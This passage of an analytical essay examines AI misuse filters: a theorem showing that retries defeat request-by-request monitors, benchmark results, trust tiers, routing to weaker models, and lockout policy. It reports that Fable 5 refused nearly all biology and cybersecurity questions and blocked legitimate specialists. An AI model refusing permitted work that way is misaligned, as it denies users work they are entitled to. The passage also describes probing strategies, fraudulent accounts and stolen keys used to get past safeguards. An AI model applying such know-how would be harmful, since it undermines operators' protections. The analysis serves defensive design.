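If the attacker gets one try at each request, the outcome depends on whether legitimate users keep returning on the same accounts. When they do, a new account stands out, and in the data that Sun and colleagues built, the ideal defender could stop every attack by blocking 0.80% of the legitimate requests for the same things. When legitimate users also arrived on new accounts, the figure was 17.54%. Blocking fewer legitimate requests stops proportionally fewer attacks, so with a cap of 1% in this second case, the attacker would still succeed about 94% of the time.

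Retries make this worse. For the case in which nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from legitimate ones, the theorem gives the lowest success rate that any rule can hold the attacker to:

1 − β ÷ (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1) × β)), or 0 if that is negative.

Here β is the share of these legitimate requests that the filter blocks, *d* is the share it would have to block to stop every attack if nobody retried, and *R* is the number of tries at each request. If *d* is 5% and β is capped at 1%, the attacker succeeds at least 80% of the time with one try, 90% with two and nearly 99% with sixteen.

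To stop a request permanently, the filter has to block every try. Legitimate users who want the same thing also retry, so each of them uses up several blocks of the allowance. Randomness can't remove this limit, since the theorem covers random rules too. In the one-try case, the best rule tosses a single secret coin for the whole campaign to decide whether to enforce the block.

Each answer also helps the attacker more than the defender, because the attacker learns which approach gets through, while the defender never finds out whether a block stopped an attacker or a legitimate user. In simulations, an attacker who learned only from which requests were allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

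Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks that language models refuse to do when asked directly, along with 11,393 legitimate requests for the same functions and a large set of unrelated ones. Each policy could block at most 1% of the legitimate requests for the same functions and at most 0.5% of the unrelated requests. One policy applied no defence, two used only the current request, and six used earlier requests in various ways. The tenth had an unfair advantage because it was given the function each request would provide.

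All ten policies either failed to stop the attacks or broke a cap. In the main test, the best practical policy within both caps let 97.64% of attacks succeed. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, every policy within the caps let through at least 99% of attacks after one try and 100% after two. The tenth policy stopped every attack when it pooled all users' requests, but it blocked more than 22% of the matching legitimate requests. When it kept a separate record for each linked group of accounts, it stopped no attacks. A hypothetical defender who could see where the answers went stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate users.

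Some policies looked excellent until the attacker retried. In an easier setting, used to check that the benchmark could recognise a working defence, attackers got past a simple word-pattern filter 8.75% of the time on the first try and 98.75% of the time with one retry. Testing a monitor without retries could therefore badly mislead its designer.

These results seem to contradict the gains that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues reported. One of the ten policies is adapted from their monitor, and it blocked almost nothing within the caps. However, the two tests involve different legitimate users. The original monitor had to pick out attacks from ordinary coding and chat, where related suspicious requests are unusual, and its refusal rates of 1.47% and above would have exceeded the caps. Sun and colleagues surround each attack with legitimate users asking for the same things, so similarity between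 requests no longer helps identify the attacker. The watermarking tests similarly depend on honest queries being independent.

Real traffic probably lies between the two. Sun and colleagues used synthetic tasks and constructed the matching legitimate requests, and they don't claim to know how common such requests are in practice. Their theorem also concerns harm from combining answers, so it doesn't rule out a filter that detects a request that is harmful by itself.

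They say that a defence can escape the limit by adding information that the requests don't contain, or by making the answers harder to use. The first group includes reliable linkage, reputation, payment, rate limits, privacy-preserving credentials, and trusted evidence about where answers go or what they led to. The second includes purpose-specific permissions, restricted tools, isolated environments for running the model's output, and controlled release. They add that these measures restrict access and that attackers will try to evade them.

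### What services keep, and who can read it

The largest AI companies have concluded that they need such records for their strongest models, and much of the argument with customers has been about privacy. The 30-day retention that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 mainly affected businesses that previously had "zero data retention", under which the company discards prompts and responses after processing them. As an example of what the records are meant to reveal, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the retry problem from the previous section, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

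By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires otherwise. In the earlier calculation for the example filter, 97% of the blocked requests were legitimate. If a service's flags are similarly inaccurate, most of the conversations it keeps longer, and most of those its reviewers read, come from people who did nothing wrong.

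Many businesses objected. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the company had expected the policy to be unpopular and to threaten its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. By contrast, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests, including repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts, without giving OpenAI staff access to the content. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the problem, and customers who want to appeal can choose to share more.

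Anthropic then announced a similar design in September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the 30 days of records but lets customers store them in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. The announcement doesn't give the window's length, which matters because a prober can spread requests out over time. Until the system was ready, eligible customers got zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so for some months the company could judge their traffic only one interaction at a time.

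The public beta opened on 23 November. According to Metz, Anthropic's software occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data. If it finds a possible problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer's alert includes details of the conversations. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes these alerts as case files that list the type of harm and the flagged conversations, which the customer's security team reviews and answers within seven days. Seven days may suit an investigation into stolen passwords, but an automated prober can finish long before that, so the filter still has to provide the fast part of the defence.

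Under this design, a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The firm's own reviewers can recognise legitimate work, which should help the toxicologist whose requests keep landing near the threshold. But the firm has less reason than the AI company to report its own employees.

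Abdullahi lists uploaded files, batch results, code-execution containers and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents among the beta's exclusions. Separate storage may also weaken the comparison that made the May monitor useful. If two customers' records are in separate cloud accounts under separate keys, a monitor can detect similar requests across them only if something about the content, such as an embedding, leaves both accounts. An embedding reveals much less than the text, but it is designed to capture the text's meaning, so a customer who objects to sharing the text may also object to sharing the embedding.

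## Setting the threshold by how far a user is trusted

A toxicologist and a poisoner can send a filter exactly the same words, and no scorer could tell them apart from the text alone. But the service may have other information about the sender. It can give each user a trust level based on identity checks and past behaviour, and the filter can use that level to set a different threshold for each user.

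### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a request is harmful with probability *P*. If the filter blocks it, there is a 1 − *P* chance of a false positive, which costs *F*. If the filter allows it, there is a chance *P* of a missed attack, which costs *M*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*P* × *M* > (1 − *P*) × *F*, or equivalently *P* ÷ (1 − *P*) > *F* ÷ *M*.

The left side of the second version is the odds that the request is harmful. If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a false positive, as in the first section, the filter should block whenever the odds exceed 1 to 1,000. Almost all requests just above that threshold are legitimate, but blocking them still does less expected harm than allowing them.

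The odds that a request is harmful are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before the filter reads the request, and they depend on who sent it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often harmful requests get this score than legitimate ones do. For an unknown account with prior odds of 1 in 10,000, the filter should block only if the ratio is at least 10, which matches the textbook rule in the first section. For a verified account with prior odds of 1 in 1,000,000, the ratio has to be at least 1,000.

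Suppose the example filter has a ratio of 10 at a score of 70 and 1,000 at a score of 94. Suppose also that it catches 90% of harmful requests with a threshold of 70 and 60% with a threshold of 94. The table gives the weighted total of errors per million legitimate requests, counting each false positive as 1 and each missed attack as 1,000.

| | Threshold 70 | Threshold 94 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 3,000 | 300 |
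| Unknown accounts (100 harmful requests) | 3,000 + 10,000 = 13,000 | 300 + 40,000 = 40,300 |
| Verified accounts (1 harmful request) | 3,000 + 100 = 3,100 | 300 + 400 = 700 |

Each group does best with its own threshold, and verified users get a tenth as many false positives. However, the prior odds that a request is harmful are hard to measure. If one verified request in a million is harmful, the service would have to examine about ten million to find ten cases, so in practice it will have to guess the odds.

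The harm from a missed attack can outweigh all of this. If a missed attack is a million times as bad as a false positive, the filter should block a stranger's request unless its score makes harm at least 100 times less likely than it was before scoring, which is close to blocking a whole subject. Anthropic gives a similar reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, saying that misuse there "could potentially be catastrophic".

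### Updating on flags

The same multiplication works for accounts. Suppose the filter flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones, and one account in 10,000 belongs to someone who sends harmful requests. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. The chance that it is harmful is just under 1% after one flag, 45% after two, and about 99% after three.

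But the 1% is an average over all legitimate users. The filter might flag 20% of the legitimate work of a researcher who studies dangerous pathogens. The right multiplier is then 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5, and three flags leave the odds of guilt near 1 in 100, whereas the average rate would make the researcher look almost certainly guilty.

A service can make this mistake on a large scale without noticing. A service with a million accounts might have 100 harmful ones, and 1% of the rest might belong to researchers like this one. If each account sends three requests, about 73 harmful accounts get three flags, but so do about 80 researchers and one other legitimate user, so more than half of the accounts with three flags belong to legitimate users. The average flag rate for legitimate requests is only 1.2%, and a calculation that used it would put the chance that an account with three flags is harmful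 at 98%.

The service should compare each user with people who do the same kind of work. It has to verify what that work is, because an impostor would claim to do work that gets a more lenient comparison. Verification lowers the prior odds of misuse and also lets the service choose the right flag rate for the comparison.

The figure of 99% also depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the flags are independent. Three flags on three versions of one question may be a single misjudgement repeated, and if they are counted as one flag, the chance of harm is under 1%. The second is that a harmful user sends only harmful requests. If only one in ten of the user's requests is harmful, the filter flags about 10% of them all, the multiplier drops to about 10, and three flags in a row raise the chance of harm to only 9%. Each unflagged request then lowers it slightly.

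Evidence of this kind builds up only if a user keeps the same account, and Brown and colleagues assume stable accounts in their study of covert misuse. A user who changes accounts gets the same prior odds as a stranger, unless the service can link the accounts.

### Where trust comes from, and how people fake it

| Source of trust | Why it counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Ties the account to one person | Someone verifies with a false identity, or takes over a verified account |
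| Organisation | An employer vouches for the user and can discipline them | A front company applies, or the employer itself backs the harmful work |
| Payment | Makes each account cost something | The user pays with a stolen card |
| Account age | Makes a banned account slow to replace | The user opens accounts early and waits |
| Past conduct | Makes harm less likely | The user behaves well until it matters |

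Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company shut down, describes most of these failures. In a campaign that Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, almost 5,000 fraudulent accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Across its whole service, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

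An organisation's name offers more protection, but people can use someone else's or make one up. One user in China who was designing an anti-torpedo system posed as a US defence manufacturer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) describes companies that get round its country rules by using subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

Old accounts and records of good conduct take time to build, but some harmful users have them anyway. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a group in Russia that was writing software for attack drones. The group had opened them months before the weapons work began, and it used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs. A criminal who extorted companies claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Firms pay these bounties for reports of security flaws, and a record of them makes a security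 researcher look trustworthy.

These signals still help, because losing an account that took a year of clean history and a passport check to obtain hurts an attacker much more than losing one of 5,000 disposable accounts.

Account theft limits how far the threshold can be raised for trusted users. Suppose thieves control one in 100,000 verified accounts at any moment and send as many requests as the owners did. The odds of misuse for verified accounts are then at least 1 in 100,000, ten times higher than in the example, and the likelihood ratio needed for a block falls from 1,000 to about 100. The report on misuse describes an attacker who used one stolen API key (a code that lets software use an account) for about three weeks.

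OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened this part of their programmes. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual members of its cybersecurity programme to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply return to ordinary access. Anthropic makes organisations in its programme replace API keys at least every seven days. That rule would have cut those three weeks to one at most, unless the thief could steal the new key too.

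### Verified access in practice

Anthropic offers the same model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is open only to members of trusted access programmes.

For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which replaced a single level of access in October.

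| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Most users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, building exploits | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None |

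Individuals have to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number, and for the upper tiers they need proof that they do security testing professionally, such as an accreditation. The company works with the US government to review every application for the Specialized tier.

Approval removes only some blocks. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious purpose remain prohibited in every tier, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still see blocks on permitted work. The tiers apply only to cybersecurity, so a verified penetration tester faces the same biology filter as an unverified user. This fits the expected-cost rule, because a certificate in security testing is weak evidence of whether a question about biological viruses is harmful.

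OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with an automated identity check. In April the company added further tiers for people willing to provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Verified users could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work and can examine compiled software without its source code, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has a Blue and a Red tier. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security generally. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

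Access for biology is narrower. OpenAI offers it to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. Its models then give them more detailed answers on dual-use topics, which are useful for both medicine and weapons. In August, professional biologists could not use Anthropic's Fable 5 for virology, toxicology or molecular design. Life scientists can now apply for fuller access to Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

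### Routing suspicious requests to a weaker model

Most users never apply for verification, and the companies have looked for ways to make false positives less disruptive for them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the filters that pass requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). The company reported that Opus 4.8 took over in fewer than 5% of sessions.

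In the expected-cost rule, routing lowers *F* because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. If routing cuts *F* to a tenth, the filter should act at a tenth of the odds, so a service that routes can use a stricter threshold. This probably explains how Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with such cautious filters.

Like the average flag rate, the 5% figure can be very different from what a specialist experiences. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35%. For a virologist who needs the stronger model, *F* has hardly fallen.

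Routing also assumes that the weaker model can't do much harm, so the service has to judge this separately for each subject. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 passes suspicious cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but answers biology questions itself, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology. One case in the misuse report suggests that the assumption can hold. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters on stronger models kept the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical.

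Someone can always take a refused request to another provider, which the company can't control. The operator of one platform in the same report did this automatically, using a competitor's more permissive model for prompts that Claude would refuse.

### The biology researchers

The bird flu researcher was one of five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company did not name the institutions or countries, and wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm".

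The first case began in May 2026, when the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can lead to vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide their location. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

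The other cases were similarly ambiguous. In about an hour, someone using a reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. One of them told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports.

The content of the requests couldn't show what these people intended, so Anthropic relied heavily on their conduct. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, found that in every case the company suspected them of having ties to a government or military in a banned country, deliberately concealing their location and identity, or both.

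Hiding a location is strong evidence that a user broke the location rules, but much weaker evidence that the user is dangerous, because every scientist in an unsupported country has to do it to use Claude. Harmless scientists there do so as often as dangerous ones, so the multiplier is close to 1. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. It searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Hiding the toxin's identity is stronger evidence of danger, since the location rules don't explain it, although a scientist might also do that to protect unpublished work.

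Anthropic says it issued the bans in the venom and toxin cases because the users evaded its country rules. A rule like that is easier to apply fairly than a judgement of intent, because the company can check where a connection came from. But it doesn't stop someone in a supported country from asking the same questions, and the filter let most of the venom and toxin work through by design.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its strongest biology abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support this only in part. The people involved were working scientists, some with state funding, so a check on identity and employer might well have confirmed everything they said. Anthropic also mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A service could have verified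 such a person's name, job and good faith without learning what the research was for.

### Who can't get trusted

Verification helps people who can document who they are, and several groups of legitimate users can't do so easily.

Newcomers have no record to show. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. The newsletter's impression was that early approvals went to people with public work tied to a known organisation, such as published research or conference talks. The Red Team tier sets explicit requirements for small testing firms without an accreditation. They must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or similar proof.

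Independent researchers can reach only the lowest cybersecurity tier at Anthropic, however skilled they are. OpenAI's biology programme doesn't admit individuals. Access can also depend on payment. Anthropic's programme excludes its free plan, and one user in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lost trusted access in July after leaving an eligible paid plan and could not get it back after resubscribing.

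Verification can also fail for users with valid documents. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company passed the identity check but still got a message that the account might be ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same researcher instantly. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter, reports that the check kept failing for both a national ID and a passport. Both accounts are forum posts by people who had problems, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

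Nationality can override all other grounds for trusting a user. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, citing a method of getting past the safeguards. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and called this the only way to comply. Anthropic presumably didn't know the nationality of most of its users. DIGIT reported that access to Mythos 5 began to return after government approval on 26 June, starting with a group of US organisations.

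Trust levels can also raise the false positive rate for people who stay unverified. Suppose half of the legitimate users on the example filter get verified and none of the harmful ones do. The prior odds for everyone else double to 1 in 5,000, so the likelihood ratio needed for a block falls from 10 to 5. If the ratio changes steadily with the score, the threshold for unverified users drops from 70 to about 66.4, and their false positive rate rises from 0.30% to 0.44%, only because other people got verified. A service can avoid this by keeping the old threshold for unverified users and accepting the extra missed attacks, but the expected-cost rule supports that choice only if the designer counts unfairness to unverified users as part of *F*.

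## Escalating from delay to lockout

A service sets a user's first threshold based on what it knows at sign-up. As the user accumulates flags, the service must decide how to respond. The table lists the usual responses, from mildest to most severe.

| Response to repeated flags | Effect on a prober | Effect on a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | None at first, but it supplies evidence for later | None, apart from the stored data |
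| Slower answers | A longer search, unless the prober uses many accounts | A wait |
| Tighter threshold | The threshold moves while the prober is searching for it | More false positives |
| Weaker model | A request that gets through earns a less useful answer | Worse answers |
| Human review | A person may recognise the pattern | A stranger reads the conversations |
| Temporary lockout | Lost time on that account | No access for minutes or days |
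| Ban | The account is gone and needs replacing | The account is gone unless an appeal succeeds |

### Delays, tighter thresholds and weaker models

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for businesses that build products on its models, describes a delay as the first response to a suspicious user. OpenAI holds back the answer while it runs further checks, then either releases it or stops the request. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI extended the delay to whole accounts. If an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may run the checks for a while on everything the account sends to two of the GPT-5.6 models. New risky activity extends the period. Users who don't want to wait can choose a faster, weaker model.

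According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and it removes them after a period with few or no violations. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts that it considers higher risk. Under this boundary, the model refuses most security requests that could serve either defence or attack, which the normal boundary usually allows.

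A legitimate user can get stuck at a stricter threshold. Suppose a specialist sends 50 requests a day, the example filter wrongly blocks 2% of them at its threshold of 70, and three blocks in a day lower the threshold to 60. For legitimate users as a whole, that change raises false positives from 3,000 to 7,000 per million. If the specialist's false positives rise in the same proportion, to about 4.7%, the chance of three or more blocks in a day rises from 7.8% to 41%. These extra blocks can then keep the threshold at 60. The service can avoid this by counting only requests that score 70 or more, even while the lower threshold is in force.

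OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how OpenAI rerouted traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, an older and weaker model, when its monitors detected suspicious security activity. Affected users could get the stronger model back by joining the trusted access programme. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme wouldn't suit everyone and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. That would keep a flagged request from affecting a legitimate user's other, harmless work, but OpenAI would lose some of the evidence it gets from looking across a user's requests.

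The service also has to decide what to tell the user. A warning lets a legitimate user explain or change course, but it also alerts a prober to change accounts. Secrecy, however, can damage trust. When Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, critics argued that this made all of the company's releases hard to trust, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

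A reasonable compromise is to tell users which response applies to them, how long it may last and how to contest it, while keeping the exact count private. OpenAI's first help page on the GPT-5.6 checks came close to this by explaining the account-level checks and saying that a notice didn't by itself mean the user had broken the rules. A later version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, keeps that reassurance but no longer explains account-level checks, so a user whose every request has slowed down can't learn why from that page.

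### How many flags, and how fast they expire

A block count that never expires would eventually lead to a ban for almost everyone. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.3% of requests, a user who sends 50 requests a day reaches a third block after about 20 days on average.

If the count resets every midnight, a patient prober can avoid a limit of three by stopping at two blocks a day. The service could instead halve the count each day. Two blocks a day would then bring the count to 2 on the first day and 3 on the second, so the prober would have to slow down to about one block a day. But the specialist with a 2% error rate also averages one block a day, and would reach the limit by chance on nearly one day in five. A slower decay would catch more of the patient probers but also more of the specialists. No decay rate can separate the two groups if both are blocked equally often.

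### Turning bans into a cost

Bans make probing expensive only if accounts are expensive. Write *c* for the full cost of replacing an account, including any fee, identity check and waiting time. If the service bans at the *k*th block, a search that produces *B* blocks costs roughly

(*B* ÷ *k*) × *c*.

Locating the threshold to 0.1 point near the centre of the linear band from 60 to 80 produces about 5,000 blocks. If the service bans an account at its third block, that uses up about 1,667 accounts. The ten-step search against a fixed filter produces five blocks and needs two accounts. At an assumed $10 per account, the search costs about $16,700 against the band and $20 against the fixed filter.

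The queries cost little compared with the accounts. The UK AI Security Institute spent $330 on the 660,000 queries in its search, using accounts exempt from bans. If the filter had blocked one query in ten and the service had banned each account at its third block, the search would have used up 22,000 accounts, which would cost $220,000 at the same assumed price.

Many services, however, give accounts away. At $0.10 each, 1,667 accounts cost $167, and a prober who can create them automatically loses little else. Raising the price would help but would also burden every legitimate newcomer. A designer should work out *c* before choosing *k*, because even the strictest ban achieves almost nothing if *c* is close to zero.

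### One success needs few tries

A ban is much less effective against someone who wants a single answer. If the filter uses fresh randomness on each try and bans an account at the third block, the sender gets up to three tries per account, and a harmful request that scores 75 gets through on 58% of accounts. On average, the sender loses fewer than one account for each success.

The next table varies the count. The last two columns show how often a legitimate user who sends 50 requests a day would reach each count within a day, if the filter's errors are independent.

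| Lock out at block number | Accounts needed to locate the threshold | Chance that a request scoring 75 passes on one account | Days with a lockout, 2% wrongly blocked | Days with a lockout, 0.3% wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 25% | 64% | 14% |
| 3 | 1,667 | 58% | 7.8% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 76% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 500 | 94% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Even the harshest rule, a lockout at the first block, lets a quarter of accounts get the request through, and it would lock out an ordinary user about one day in seven. Repeatable randomness doesn't change these odds for a sender who rewords the request on every try. Under the deterrence condition, a ban at the third block would deter this sender only if they valued keeping the account at least about 1.4 times as much as getting the answer.

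OpenAI's system card for Astra defends this approach by arguing that someone trying to cause severe biological or chemical harm would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so the company relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to create friction. The example partly supports this. Each success at a score of 75 comes with three blocks on average, so a project that needs 50 such answers would use up about 50 accounts, compared with fewer than one for a single answer. The argument is weaker where one answer enables most of the harm, such as a working exploit for a software flaw. The filter then has to block the request every time, because a ban would come too late.

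### Why lockouts fall on the same people

In the table, a user is locked out about once in eight working years if the filter wrongly blocks 0.3% of their requests, and about 20 times a year if it wrongly blocks 2%.

In practice, false positives are spread unevenly across users because they depend on what each user is working on. Vaughan (2026) reports that false positives from the classifier that guards OpenAI's Codex against cyber misuse cluster around particular kinds of software development. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of requests from a tenth of its legitimate users and about 0.11% from the rest. The average is still 0.3%, but the service locks out 0.79% of users on a given day, 16 times as many as if the errors were evenly spread. Nearly all of the users locked out belong to the tenth with the higher error rate.

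Errors also cluster in time, because a user whose question the filter blocks will probably ask a follow-up, and the filter will probably block that too. If a user's 0.3% error rate came entirely from runs of three errors, each run would cause a lockout, and lockouts would occur on about 5% of days instead of 0.05%. If the filter randomizes again on each attempt, a legitimate user who keeps resending a request that scores 75 has a 42% chance of hitting the limit before it passes.

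Counting several blocks on the same subject as one flag would fix most of this, but it would also let a prober retry without penalty. A better compromise is to count them as one flag towards a ban but count each one towards a delay, since a legitimate user can put up with a delay.

Clustering also affects how many reviewers the service needs. If a million legitimate users each send 50 requests a day, and a person spends ten minutes reviewing every case that reaches three blocks, evenly spread errors produce about 480 cases a day, enough work for ten full-time reviewers. The uneven errors above produce about 7,900 cases and need more than 160 reviewers. If errors are uneven, a service with only ten reviewers will end up with a long queue or with reviewers who approve lockouts without reading the cases closely.

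### What password guessing teaches

Login systems have faced the same choice for decades, since someone guessing passwords also submits many requests and learns from each rejection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules for federal agencies in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account before the system disables that way of logging in. NIST based this limit partly on the odds of guessing a six-digit code, which are 1 in 10,000 over 100 attempts. Agencies may set lower limits.

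Others have recommended much stricter limits. Liu, Squires and colleagues compared several in *Account Lockouts*. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advised a 30-minute lockout after five failures, while Microsoft advised 15 minutes after ten for its Windows Server software. Blocki and Zhang (2022) write in *DALock* that researchers also disagree, having argued for limits of 3, 5 and 10.

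Guidance generally favours starting with delay. NIST suggests waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as an account nears its limit, so that an attacker is less likely to lock out the real owner. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, a requirement in a widely used web security standard, lists soft lockouts and ever-increasing delays among suitable controls and caps failures at 100 an hour per account. Neither includes a trial comparing delays with lockouts, and websites have often been laxer than both. In *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that 131 of 182 websites allowed frequent failed logins without any lockout or slowdown.

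Growing delays work well with a random band. Suppose the wait doubles after each block, from 30 seconds to a maximum of an hour. A legitimate user who hits three blocks waits three and a half minutes in total, while the prober's 5,000 blocks take about 208 days on one account. But the delays barely affect someone who needs only one success. A request scoring 75 has a 58% chance of passing within three tries, which involve at most 90 seconds of waiting.

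Clearing the count of failed attempts after a success, as NIST recommends for passwords, would be a mistake for an AI filter. The right password is good evidence that the account's owner has logged in, but a request that passes a filter gives no comparable evidence about the user. If passes cleared the count, any harmless request would reset the wait to 30 seconds, and the 208-day search would take under two days. NIST's limit of 100 failed attempts doesn't suit a filter either, because a guess at a six-digit code succeeds one time in a million, while a request that scores 75 passes one time in four.

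Blocki and Zhang's method, DALock, transfers better. It counts some failures more heavily than others. Attackers tend to try the most popular passwords, whereas a forgetful owner mostly mistypes an unusual one, so DALock adds up the popularity of the wrong guesses and locks the account when the total passes a limit. In one simulation, attackers broke into 0.05% of accounts, compared with 1% under a three-strikes rule, and unwanted lockouts fell from 4% to 0.08%. The users were simulated, so the results might be worse with real ones.

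An AI filter could weight flags by score in the same way. On the example filter, the likelihood ratio is 10 at a score of 70 and 1,000 at 94. If each block adds the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, a block at 70 adds one point and a block at 94 adds three, so three borderline blocks count as much as one blatant one. A specialist whose requests score near the threshold would then reach the limit much more slowly than someone who sends openly harmful requests. This also helps a careful prober, whose blocks fall near the threshold too.

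### Locking out someone else

Attackers can lock a legitimate user out of an account by deliberately entering wrong passwords. MITRE's *Inducing Account Lockout*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, rates the likelihood of such attacks as high. Liu and colleagues checked 2,066 organisations and found login pages that would allow the attack at about 58% of the universities and 77% of the companies. With permission, they tested it on a dummy account at a multinational firm. The attack needed only 13 kilobytes of traffic a second, and the account stayed locked for as long as the attack continued.

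They concluded that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code, doesn't solve the problem, because the lockout policy causes it. They propose counting failed logins separately for each source, so that a stranger's failures don't affect the owner's devices. Some systems instead exempt important accounts from lockout. Extreme Networks' *Denial of service implications* warns that these accounts may then become targets for password guessing. An AI service that exempts trusted users from escalation would likewise make their accounts more attractive to thieves.

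The simplest version of the attack doesn't work against AI services, because a stranger normally has to get into an account before adding flags to it. Lockout is still a risk for the many businesses that send all their customers' requests through one account with an AI company. If 10,000 customers each sent 50 requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 1,500 false positives a day, roughly one a minute, so a flat limit of three would cut the business off within minutes. Even with a higher limit, one hostile customer could deliberately trigger enough flags to get the business cut off.

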